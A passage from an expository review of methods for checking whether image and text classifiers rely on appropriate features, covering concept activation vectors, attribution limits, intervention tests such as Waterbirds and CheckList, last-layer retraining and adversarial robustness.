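3. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector, v.
4. For each picture of a zebra, the user calculates whether moving the activations slightly in the direction v would raise the zebra score.

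The last step multiplies the gradient of the zebra score by v. If a layer had only two units, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and a gradient of (2, −1) for one picture, the result would be 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. This is positive, so more "stripiness" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive result. Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the process, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ reliably from 0.5.

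The TCAV score depends only on whether each result is positive, not on its size. A concept that raised the zebra score by a tiny amount in every picture would get a TCAV score of 1.0, so a high TCAV score is weak evidence that a model relies heavily on a concept.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, varying how often the caption was wrong. They then removed the captions. If a network stayed accurate, it must have been using the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched these results.

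Fifty crowd workers did not get the same information from heat maps. They looked at maps from two attribution methods, one of them integrated gradients, and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right.

### Checking a model against written statements

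Collecting examples of every concept takes work, and a network may not represent each concept as a clear direction. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) avoids collecting examples by using CLIP, which places pictures and text in the same vector space. A phrase such as "a photo of a metallic object" therefore already corresponds to a direction in that space.

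The team learned a formula for translating an image classifier's internal activations into CLIP's space. They could then write statements such as "if the model outputs 'truck', wheels are more strongly present than ears" and have a solver search for a counterexample. The solver searched whole regions of possible activations, including combinations that no test image had produced.

They tried this on a ResNet18 classifier with ten classes and 96.7% accuracy. The statements held only in small regions. Some of the regions without violations contained just one possible input, so the result there was trivial. In a small enough region, a statement about wheels can also hold for a classifier that ignores wheels, because every point in the region represents a picture with wheels. The translation into CLIP's space also accounted for only about 79% of the variation on test pictures.

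Choosing the statements was another difficulty. For the experiment, Mangal and colleagues counted a concept as relevant to a class if it appeared in more than 70% of the training pictures of that class. This rule made "text" relevant to trucks, presumably because many trucks have lettering on their sides. Text looks like a spurious feature, since a truck without lettering is still a truck. The team expected experts to supply the statements in practice.

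Some newer methods try to name units automatically. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) examined 64 units in a network that recognises types of scene. The researchers proposed a label for each unit and confirmed it if at least 80% of web pictures with that label activated the unit. Thirty-two labels passed, including "crosswalk" and "skyscraper", and 29 of these also passed a statistical comparison with other pictures. A unit labelled "cars" was one of the three that failed the comparison, with an average response of 1.66 to cars and 1.59 to other things. The study measured only what activates a unit. Leino and colleagues' chainsaw result is a reason not to assume that an active unit affects the output.

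### The judgement that remains

Even if an explanation is accurate, a validator still has to decide whether the highlighted region or concept is appropriate. TCAV produces the same kind of number for a core feature and a spurious one. Kim and colleagues found that one network's "apron" class was sensitive to pictures of women, which they treated as a bias, and that the "dogsled" class was sensitive to Siberian huskies, which they treated as common sense. A stricter validator might also object to the sensitivity to huskies, since other breeds can pull a sled.

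Judging whether a model's features suit a specialist task requires specialist knowledge. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and TCAV showed that its "mild" grade was sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of moderate disease. A doctor who saw this said she would want the model to give that sign less weight. Someone without her training would have seen only that the model responded to a sign of eye disease.

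### Finding a fault nobody has mentioned

In most of these tests, the researchers knew which feature to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the user doesn't. Its hypothetical user is an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

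They used hand X-rays labelled by stage of bone development, knee X-rays, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they added a spurious feature to one class, either a small text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, every hand X-ray in the "pre-puberty" class might carry the tag "MGH".

To confirm that a model had learned the planted feature, the team added the feature to pictures that the model had not assigned to the planted class. They called the model spurious if this changed its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and normal if each of the three features did so less than 10% of the time. They could then compare explanations of models whose faults they knew.

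For attribution methods, they measured how closely each heat map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the planted feature. As a rule of thumb, they treated similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the averages for the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of a picture.

| Method | Tag present, model relies on it | Tag present, model ignores it | Blur present, model relies on it |
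|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted the tag when a model relied on it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the model ignored it. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better when the model ignored it (0.76) than when the model relied on it (0.71). A validator who saw a bright tag could therefore have rejected a sound model. The blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

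An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may inspect only pictures without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal models on such pictures and concluded that the maps gave no useful warning. The numbers alone are less clear, because the maps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods on the hand X-rays. But an engineer would not normally have a normal version of the model to compare against, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

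TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes if the user tested for them by name, but it could not detect the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. The scores for legitimate concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, did not reveal that anything was wrong. Methods that find concepts automatically might help, but the one Adebayo and colleagues examined starts by cutting pictures into segments, and it isolated the tag in only 25% of cases.

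The study also tested a method that finds the training pictures with the most influence on an output. It worked if the user started with a picture containing the planted feature. Otherwise it could falsely reassure the user, because the most influential pictures were more likely to come from the correct class when the model relied on that feature.

Finally, 200 people assessed models that identify dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend each one, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious features but not others. The table shows the median ratings.

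| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. Calling the explanations "ineffective" for the other groups may be slightly too harsh, because SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3 among people with no warning. That drop might be enough to make a careful validator investigate further, but not to stop a hospital from buying the model. Only 51 of the participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, so experienced validators might do better.

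### Attempts since then

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the conclusion and argues that some explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a measure that researchers can apply to every type of explanation. The two positions are compatible if explanations contain information about a fault that people can't easily see. In that case, software that searches many explanations for patterns could do better than a person looking at them one by one. Lapuschkin and colleagues' work supports this, since they found the aeroplane padding only after grouping their heat maps automatically.

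A test on sound recordings is encouraging. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a system that looks for sounds that recur in the explanations of many recordings. Its developers planted five spurious correlations in training data, and their classifiers learned four of them. The system clearly identified three of those four but described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms about models that had not learned a shortcut. However, the test was small, and a planted sound may be easier to isolate than a real one.

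Validators can also trace faults back to the training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) linked each output to specific regions of specific training pictures. This exposed shortcuts, based on small patches, that ordinary attribution methods had missed. The method may suit a validator who has access to the training data but doesn't know which pictures to test, although someone still has to recognise that the patch is irrelevant.

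### What attributions can't guarantee

Better software can't remove every limit of explanation methods. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, may do no better than guessing on some questions.

Suppose a validator wants to know whether a model's output changes when one feature moves slightly from its current value. The validator sees only the attribution scores and uses them to flag or clear the model. Call the test's sensitivity the lowest probability with which it flags any model that does respond to the feature, and its specificity the lowest probability with which it clears any model that doesn't. The theorem is that

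specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If a test always flags at least 90% of the models that respond, it therefore cannot be guaranteed to clear more than 10% of those that don't. No test has a better guaranteed trade-off than tossing a coin, which flags 50% of the first group and clears 50% of the second.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output.
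- The method is linear. If a model is just a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The baseline includes values outside the small range that the validator is asking about.
- The model could be any of a rich set of functions, including ones made of a few straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks can represent such functions.

An example with one feature shows why the result holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the current value be 2, and consider three models:

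- min(x, 1), the function that Sundararajan and colleagues used against the gradient, is flat at x = 2.
- x/2 is rising at x = 2.
- A function that follows 2x up to x = 1 and 3 − x after that is falling at x = 2.

All three have an output of 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current value, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in each case. A validator can't tell from this score whether a slight increase in the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The plain gradient shows this correctly for a small enough change, even though it was misleading about the comparison with the baseline.

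This result concerns the worst case and does not show that attributions are usually wrong for the networks people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing on almost all of them. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. However, the image experiments changed one pixel at a time by up to 10% of its range, which is very different from removing a tennis ball. They are therefore better evidence against interpreting individual pixels than against interpreting a whole bright region.

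Validators should define the question first and then, where possible, answer it by running the model on changed inputs. This can take many runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that testing ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, would take about 20,000 runs to detect a meaningful response over 90% of the time with no false alarms.

More recently, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved that no ranking of closely correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair in order) at once. Suppose a ball and a lead nearly always appear together in pictures of dogs. One trained network may rely more on the ball, and another, equally accurate, more on the lead. A single ranking for both networks must either be wrong about one of them or leave the pair unranked, and a ranking that is right about each will change when the developer retrains. This matters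 less to a validator who approves one particular trained model, because the ranking only has to be right about that model.

### Is careful validation better?

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that careful validation serves medicine better than explanations of single predictions. A doctor cannot easily judge a model from one patient's heat map, and the results with crowd workers suggest that a wrong reading can feel as convincing as a right one. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, also warn that an explanation can be persuasive yet provide little evidence that a prediction is dependable. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) calls the available approaches "somewhat unsatisfactory", but says doctors should still be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial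 to an output.

The best reply to Ghassemi and colleagues' objection is that researchers have used explanations to find real faults that validation missed, such as the copyright tag and the rule about asthma. They were examining the models before anyone relied on them, and had time to compare many explanations and check what they found. The objection is much stronger against showing a heat map to a doctor at the bedside.

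Explanations and validation can also support each other. For example, DeGrave and colleagues combined heat maps with edited X-rays and an external test.

Published successes probably make explanation methods look more reliable than they are, because a team that inspects its heat maps and misses a fault has nothing to report.

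## Can changing the inputs show which features a model uses?

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses a feature is an intervention test, in which a validator changes that feature of an input, holds the rest fixed and records whether the output changes. If erasing the tennis ball from a picture of a dog switches the output from "dog" to "cat", the validator can conclude that the classifier was using the ball without having to interpret a heat map.

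A correlation between a feature and an output is much weaker evidence that the model uses the feature. Suppose half the pictures on the website in the earlier example show dogs and half show cats, and the shape classifier is right on 92% of them. It will output "dog" for 88% of the pictures with a ball and 12% of those without one, even though it ignores balls, because most of the pictures with balls show dogs. Erasing the balls would change none of the shape classifier's outputs, but it would change the ball classifier's output on every picture that had a ball.

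In symbols, the effect of a feature on one input is

d = f(x₁) − f(x₀),

where x₁ and x₀ are versions of the input with and without the feature, and f is the model's score. The validator should look at the individual differences as well as their average. If a ball raises the "dog" score in half of the pictures and lowers it equally in the other half, the average is zero but the model still uses the ball. Sensitivity analysis in banks is a similar exercise, though it often involves only slight changes to a number.

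In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) tested whether a measure built from such differences predicts real failures. The experiment used computer-generated scenes, in which a program can change a wall's colour and nothing else, an edit that is harder to make in photographs. Networks learned to name an object's shape from scenes in which the wall colour usually went with the shape. Across 52 saved stages of training, networks that responded more to the wall than to the shape lost more accuracy on scenes that reversed the pairing of colours and shapes (correlation 0.94).

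### Swapped backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested how much image classifiers depend on backgrounds. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. A ResNet-50 network correctly classified 96.2% of the original pictures but only 76.3% of those whose background came from a randomly chosen class.

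Misleading backgrounds caused only part of this fall, because cutting and pasting also leaves rough edges and traces of the old background. As a control, the team pasted objects onto backgrounds from other pictures of the same class, and the network scored 82.3%. The 6.0-point difference between the two edited sets is the better estimate of the effect of a misleading background. A validator who compared the random backgrounds with the original pictures would have estimated that effect at about 20 points.

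The team also trained a ResNet-50 only on pictures from the nine classes. The two networks did almost equally well on the original pictures, but the second depended far more on the background.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Original | Background from same class | Background from random class | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| The nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |

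Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. More training pictures and finer categories each reduced the gap only slightly.

They also searched for the worst-case background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found one that made a classifier output the background's class. We can infer little from this about how often an ordinary change of scene would fool the classifier. From the pictures that a classifier labelled correctly before the background was swapped and wrongly afterwards, they estimate that it needed the background to get about 35% of pictures right. That count must include some pictures that the editing spoiled.

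Researchers still test models by swapping the backgrounds of pictures. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares several ways of training a model on pictures and text. The resulting models have similar accuracy on ordinary held-out pictures, but swapping the backgrounds lowers their accuracy by different amounts, and the model trained with the paper's own method loses the least.

### Water birds on land

Validators can also compare accuracy between groups of inputs, including groups where the suspect feature conflicts with the label. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset for this purpose. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted 95% of the water birds onto water backgrounds, 95% of the land birds onto land backgrounds, and the rest onto the opposite background. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 show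 a water bird on land.

A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% in its worst group. The conflicting groups are too small to lower the average much. Water birds on land, for example, make up only 1.2% of the training data.

The test set has equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and on water, which allows a precise score for the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group's score by its share of the training data, so the 97.3% estimates the score a developer would have seen on an ordinary held-out set.

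They found the same pattern in two other datasets, and then retrained the networks with a method called group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, while group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise max over groups g of (average loss in g).

The table shows the accuracies before and after, with the retraining stopped early so that the networks could not simply memorise the rare examples.

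| Dataset and task | Spurious feature | Average | Worst group | Average, group DRO | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds: water or land bird | Background | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA: blond or dark hair | Gender | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | Words such as "never" | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO requires a group label for each training example, but the grouping can be rough. One variant of the CelebA experiment replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with gender and 37.8% for ordinary training with similar settings.

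The Waterbirds result is better evidence of what causes the errors than the CelebA result. The team chose the Waterbirds backgrounds, so for each kind of bird, a difference in error rates between land and water is probably due to the background. Nobody assigned gender to the faces in CelebA, so blond men may also differ from blond women in hair length or lighting, and any of these differences could contribute to the errors. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) notes that Waterbirds also has faults, including some wrong labels.

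### Test suites for text

Words are easier to swap than backgrounds. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models in three ways:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers, such as "The food is not poor", which a model should not label negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a message to an airline.
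- A directional test makes a change that should move the output one way. Adding "You are lame" should not make a message more positive.

Invariance tests are intervention tests for spurious features, while directional tests can show whether a model responds properly to a core feature. The team used CheckList to test three commercial services that rate text as positive, negative or neutral, along with two research models. The table gives some of the failure rates from late 2019.

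| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Replace a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Replace a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Negate a negative word | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Negate it at the end of the sentence | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

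The last row uses sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." BERT failed 84.8% of these, although it was right on 91.5% of the held-out examples that contained some form of negation. The held-out examples evidently didn't require it to handle this kind of negation.

The clearest case of a spurious feature came from a question-answering model. The team gave it statements such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time when the doctor was a woman, but wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time when the doctor was a man. The pattern reversed for "secretary". The sentences differed only in the names and the profession, so the model must have been using gender when it should have used the word "not".

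Passing such a test proves little. All three commercial services rated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

### A protocol for validators

These designs suggest a procedure that a validator could follow before approving a model:

1. List the suspect features with people who know the task and people who know how the data were collected. A radiologist might mention chest tubes, and a technician might mention the markers in the corner of an X-ray.
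2. Build conflict cases, in which each suspect feature points to the wrong label. Real examples are best. If they have to be edited, make a control set with the same kind of edit but no conflict.
3. Set the pass threshold before testing. For example, the model might fail if any group scores more than 5 points below the average, or if removing the feature changes more than 2% of outputs.
4. Report the accuracy of every group with its margin of error, and lead with the worst group.
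5. After any repair, repeat all the tests on new cases, including the tests that the model passed the first time.

The thresholds in step 3 are examples, and stricter ones would suit a model whose mistakes are dangerous. Setting them in advance matters because almost any result can look acceptable to a team that wants to release its model.

Small groups make step 4 difficult. If a model gets 60% of 56 conflict cases right, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way. With 500 cases it is about 4 points.

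A study by Ribeiro and colleagues suggests that step 1 is worth some effort. They asked 18 people to test a language model for two hours. Those without help found an average of 2.2 significant faults, while those given a short list of abilities to consider, such as handling negation and the order of events, found 5.5. Adding software for generating test sentences raised the average only to 6.2, so the list evidently accounted for most of the improvement. In a separate five-hour session, the Microsoft team responsible for one of the commercial services found many faults that its own extensive testing had missed.

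### Where intervention tests fall short

A validator can only change a feature that somebody has thought of. The Waterbirds test works because its designers deliberately linked the background to the type of bird, so they knew to vary it. A validator who suspected the birds' size and varied only that would have missed the model's reliance on the background.

Edited inputs can also be unnatural. When Xiao and colleagues blanked out objects with rectangles, the size of each rectangle still hinted at what was there. A network trained only on objects on black backgrounds scored about 23% on these pictures, when guessing would score 11%. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses objects on black, white and noisy backgrounds as controls, which at least reduces the risk that a result depends on one kind of artificial picture.

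Lei You's work measures how large such effects can be using DECAF, which gradually reveals two versions of a picture from an uninformative start and compares the model's responses along the way with its response to the complete pictures. In an audit of 72 classifiers using pictures with swapped backgrounds, changing only how the pictures were revealed increased the total response by nearly 80%, but the part that agreed with the final difference barely changed. Most of the increase came from responses that occurred while the pictures were partly hidden and disappeared once they were complete. A validator who tests a model by hiding parts of an image could mistake such a response for reliance on a feature.

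Some features are hard to change separately. An applicant's income can't rise while debt and the ratio of debt to income both stay fixed, so changing income alone gives the model inputs that describe an applicant who could not exist. In a photograph, making a dog's muzzle longer also changes its outline and the shadows on its face. The validator may have to test such features as a group and accept a less specific answer about which ones the model uses.

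A model can also pass a test by ignoring one spurious feature and using another. A classifier trained to ignore balls may come to rely on leads, and a test that changes only the balls will not reveal this. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, cites a finding that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increases its reliance on others. Step 5 therefore includes the tests that the model has already passed.

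### Searching for groups nobody suspected

Several tools now look for groups of inputs on which a model fails, without the user specifying which feature to test. Most group similar errors together, in the hope that a person will recognise what the inputs have in common. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared five such methods on datasets with known faults. They matched each known failing group to the closest group the method found, then checked how many of the found group's ten most typical pictures belonged to the known group.

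For ordinary networks, the best method got 53% of these pictures right on Waterbirds, 61% on CelebA and 75% on MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors. However, when the team counted every picture in the groups found by Domino, the best method on Waterbirds, only 5% belonged to the matching failing group. A validator who looked at the top ten might notice the background, but the full group would be mostly noise.

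The paper's own method, CB-SLICE, scored 78% to 83% on Waterbirds. It works only on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named properties such as wing colour and then use these to choose the label. Someone has to supply labels for the properties, and in this experiment the labelled properties included the background. CB-SLICE therefore only had to pick the feature at fault from a list, which is easier than discovering one that nobody had named.

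*UNBOX* (2026) needs less access. It generates images that a classifier confidently assigns to a class and has another model describe them. Using the most common descriptions to correct a Waterbirds classifier gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.6%. But Waterbirds has one strong, planted correlation, and *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that most tests of these search methods use similar artificial correlations. These methods may do worse on real faults, which can be subtler and more numerous.

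Searching many groups also produces false alarms. If a validator checks 20 independent properties that have no effect on errors, each with a 5% chance of looking important, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, guard against this by splitting the examples in two. They search one half for patterns, using shuffled data to estimate how large a difference can arise by chance. They report a pattern only if it reappears in the other half with a difference of at least 10 points, a minimum they fixed beforehand.

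The precaution makes true differences hard to detect in small samples. In simulations with 55 to 80 examples in each half, the procedure confirmed true differences of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. Differences had to be at least 36 points for it to confirm them about 80% of the time. When the procedure confirmed no patterns in a language model's errors on two public benchmarks, Repantis and colleagues rightly did not conclude that there were none.

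Other tools do not need errors at all. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, examine models that rank pictures by how well they match a piece of text. They caption every picture automatically, list the things that the captions mention, and calculate for each one

Δ = (share of top-ranked pictures that show it) − (share of all pictures that show it).

When one model ranked pictures in a collection of faces for the word "person", Asian women were over-represented among the top pictures by 18.7 percentage points. In a second collection, they were over-represented by 16.8 points. Of the 15 associations that could be checked in both collections, 14 had the same direction in both. Caption errors should not reverse the direction of an association if they are unrelated to the ranking, though they can shrink it. For example, if captions mention a smile in 70% of the pictures that have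 one and 10% of those that don't, a true difference of 20 points will appear as (0.7 − 0.1) × 20 = 12 points.

This is still an observation, not an intervention. For example, smiling people may tend to face the camera, and the model may be responding to that. SPELUNKA is most useful for suggesting more features that the model might be using, which the validator can then test by editing pictures.

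### Core features that a network doesn't use

A failed test shows that a network relies on the wrong feature, but the network may still have learned the right one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks in the usual way, then replaced only the last layer. They trained the new layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group, so that the background no longer predicted the type of bird.

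| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The last layer multiplies each value it receives from the earlier layers by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the earlier layers produce two values, one for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. With a weight of 1 on the bird and 3 on the background, a water bird on land scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the network outputs "land bird". If the weights are swapped, the score is 3 − 1 = 2, and it outputs "water bird".

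The new layer never receives the pixels, so it can't work out a bird's shape from them. If it can identify water birds on land, the values from the earlier layers must already have contained the information. The original network had a core feature and gave it too little weight. So finding a unit that responds to birds is not enough to show that a network is conceptually sound.

A second experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues supports this. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored just slightly higher, at 95.5%.

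These networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned to recognise birds there. The team therefore trained other networks from scratch on pictures with two halves. The top half showed a simple digit correlated with the label, and the bottom half showed the object that determined the label. Even when the digit always matched the label in training and the network misclassified every picture where the digit and object conflicted, a new last layer could often identify the object. It did not do so reliably when the digit always matched and the objects were cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than digits. A network can evidently fail to learn a core feature well if a simpler feature always predicts the label in training.

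Retraining the last layer also has limits on larger tasks. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet classifier rely more on shape and less on texture. They tested it on pictures where the two conflicted. Retraining only the last layer on altered pictures raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on the same altered pictures raised it to 81.4%.

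Hill and colleagues later found that most of the method's benefit comes from a better balance of groups in the retraining data, and that there is no improvement when those data are as unbalanced as the original training set. Somebody still has to label the groups or find a reasonable substitute for the labels, so the repair, like the test, depends on someone already suspecting which feature the model is misusing.

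A developer who judged the repair by average accuracy would also reject it, since the average on Waterbirds fell by 3.9 points.

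## Must a conceptually sound model resist tiny adversarial changes?

Networks respond to patterns that nobody can see, as well as to visible features such as a copyright tag or a tennis ball. An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed, usually very slightly, to make a model get it wrong. Mangal and colleagues show a well-known case in which faint noise makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. In another, a speech recogniser transcribes a recording that sounds like "What is the time?" as "Cancel my meeting".

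Datta and colleagues call resistance to small adversarial changes "a necessary condition for conceptual soundness". If they are right, a validator who finds a tiny change that causes a model to make an error could reject the model without knowing which features it uses.

### Local robustness

A model F is locally robust at an input x if, for every input x′,

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε implies F(x′) = F(x).

Here ‖x′ − x‖ₚ is the size of the change, ε is the largest size allowed, and p determines how size is measured. With p = 2, size is the straight-line distance between x and x′. With p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single number in x. For example, with p = ∞ and ε = 8/255, a pixel with a brightness of 100 out of 255 can become anything from 92 to 108.

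*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a classifier that takes a single number and outputs 1 if the number is at least about 0.695, and 0 otherwise. If the input can change by at most ε = 0.1, the classifier is locally robust at 1.0, because 0.9 still gives 1. It is not locally robust at 0.7, because 0.6 gives 0.

Any classifier of continuous inputs that gives more than one answer has a boundary between answers, so it can't be locally robust everywhere. Requiring local robustness only makes sense for inputs the model is likely to receive, and Mangal and colleagues describe the usual goal in this way.

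### The argument for requiring it

Datta and colleagues state the requirement in their abstract, and Mangal and colleagues argue for it. Their argument has four steps:

1. An adversarial change means nothing to a human.
2. The change alters the model's prediction.
3. The model is therefore responding to something meaningless.
4. A model that responds to something meaningless is not conceptually sound.

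The second step is easy to check by running the model on both versions of the input, as in any intervention test. The argument depends mostly on an unstated premise between the first step and the third, that anything meaningless to a human is irrelevant to the task.

The premise that features invisible to people are unsuitable follows almost directly from Mangal and colleagues' definition, which requires people to recognise the features as appropriate. Datta and colleagues' definition doesn't require this, so they need a further argument for the premise before their definition can support their requirement that a model resist tiny changes.

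The argument also treats soundness as all or nothing. One adversarial example shows that a pattern was enough to change the model's answer for one picture, but not how much of the model's accuracy depends on such patterns.

### Training on seemingly wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether these patterns are meaningless. They chose a new label for each training picture and made a tiny change to the picture that caused an ordinary network to output that label. A picture might still look like a dog but carry the label "frog". They then trained new networks on these relabeled pictures and tested them on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

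In one version they chose the new labels at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a "frog" and every frog a "horse". The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test pictures.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

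Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule's result is more striking because the visible shapes in its training pictures were all paired with the wrong label. A network that learned to call dog shapes "frog" would have got nearly every test picture wrong. Most of the networks' correct answers must have come from the faint patterns, which evidently also occur in ordinary pictures of frogs.

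The result with random labels is less clear. The tiny changes may have slightly strengthened visible features that fit the new label, which a network could then learn. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this with a linear classifier that could use only features too strong for tiny changes to reverse. The classifier scored 23.5% after training on the pictures with random labels, but 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on those labeled by the fixed rule. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed rule partly to exclude this explanation.

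Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the finding on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, with 62.0% accuracy for random labels and 33.4% for labels set by a fixed rule.

The patterns are therefore predictive, so the third step of the argument is wrong if "meaningless" means "uninformative about the label". The remaining dispute is whether a predictive feature is inappropriate if people can't see it. Ilyas and colleagues point out that ears or a tail are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

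A feature can predict the label without being appropriate, though. A tennis ball would also have predicted the label in test pictures from the same source. The experiment can't show whether the invisible patterns are real properties of a frog's skin or traces of how people photograph frogs.

### Changes that exploit nothing predictive

Some adversarial examples don't use predictive patterns. Crawford and colleagues call them "adversarial bugs" and identify them by training more copies of a network from different random seeds. If a change fools the original network but hardly affects the copies, it probably exploits a quirk of the original rather than a pattern in the data.

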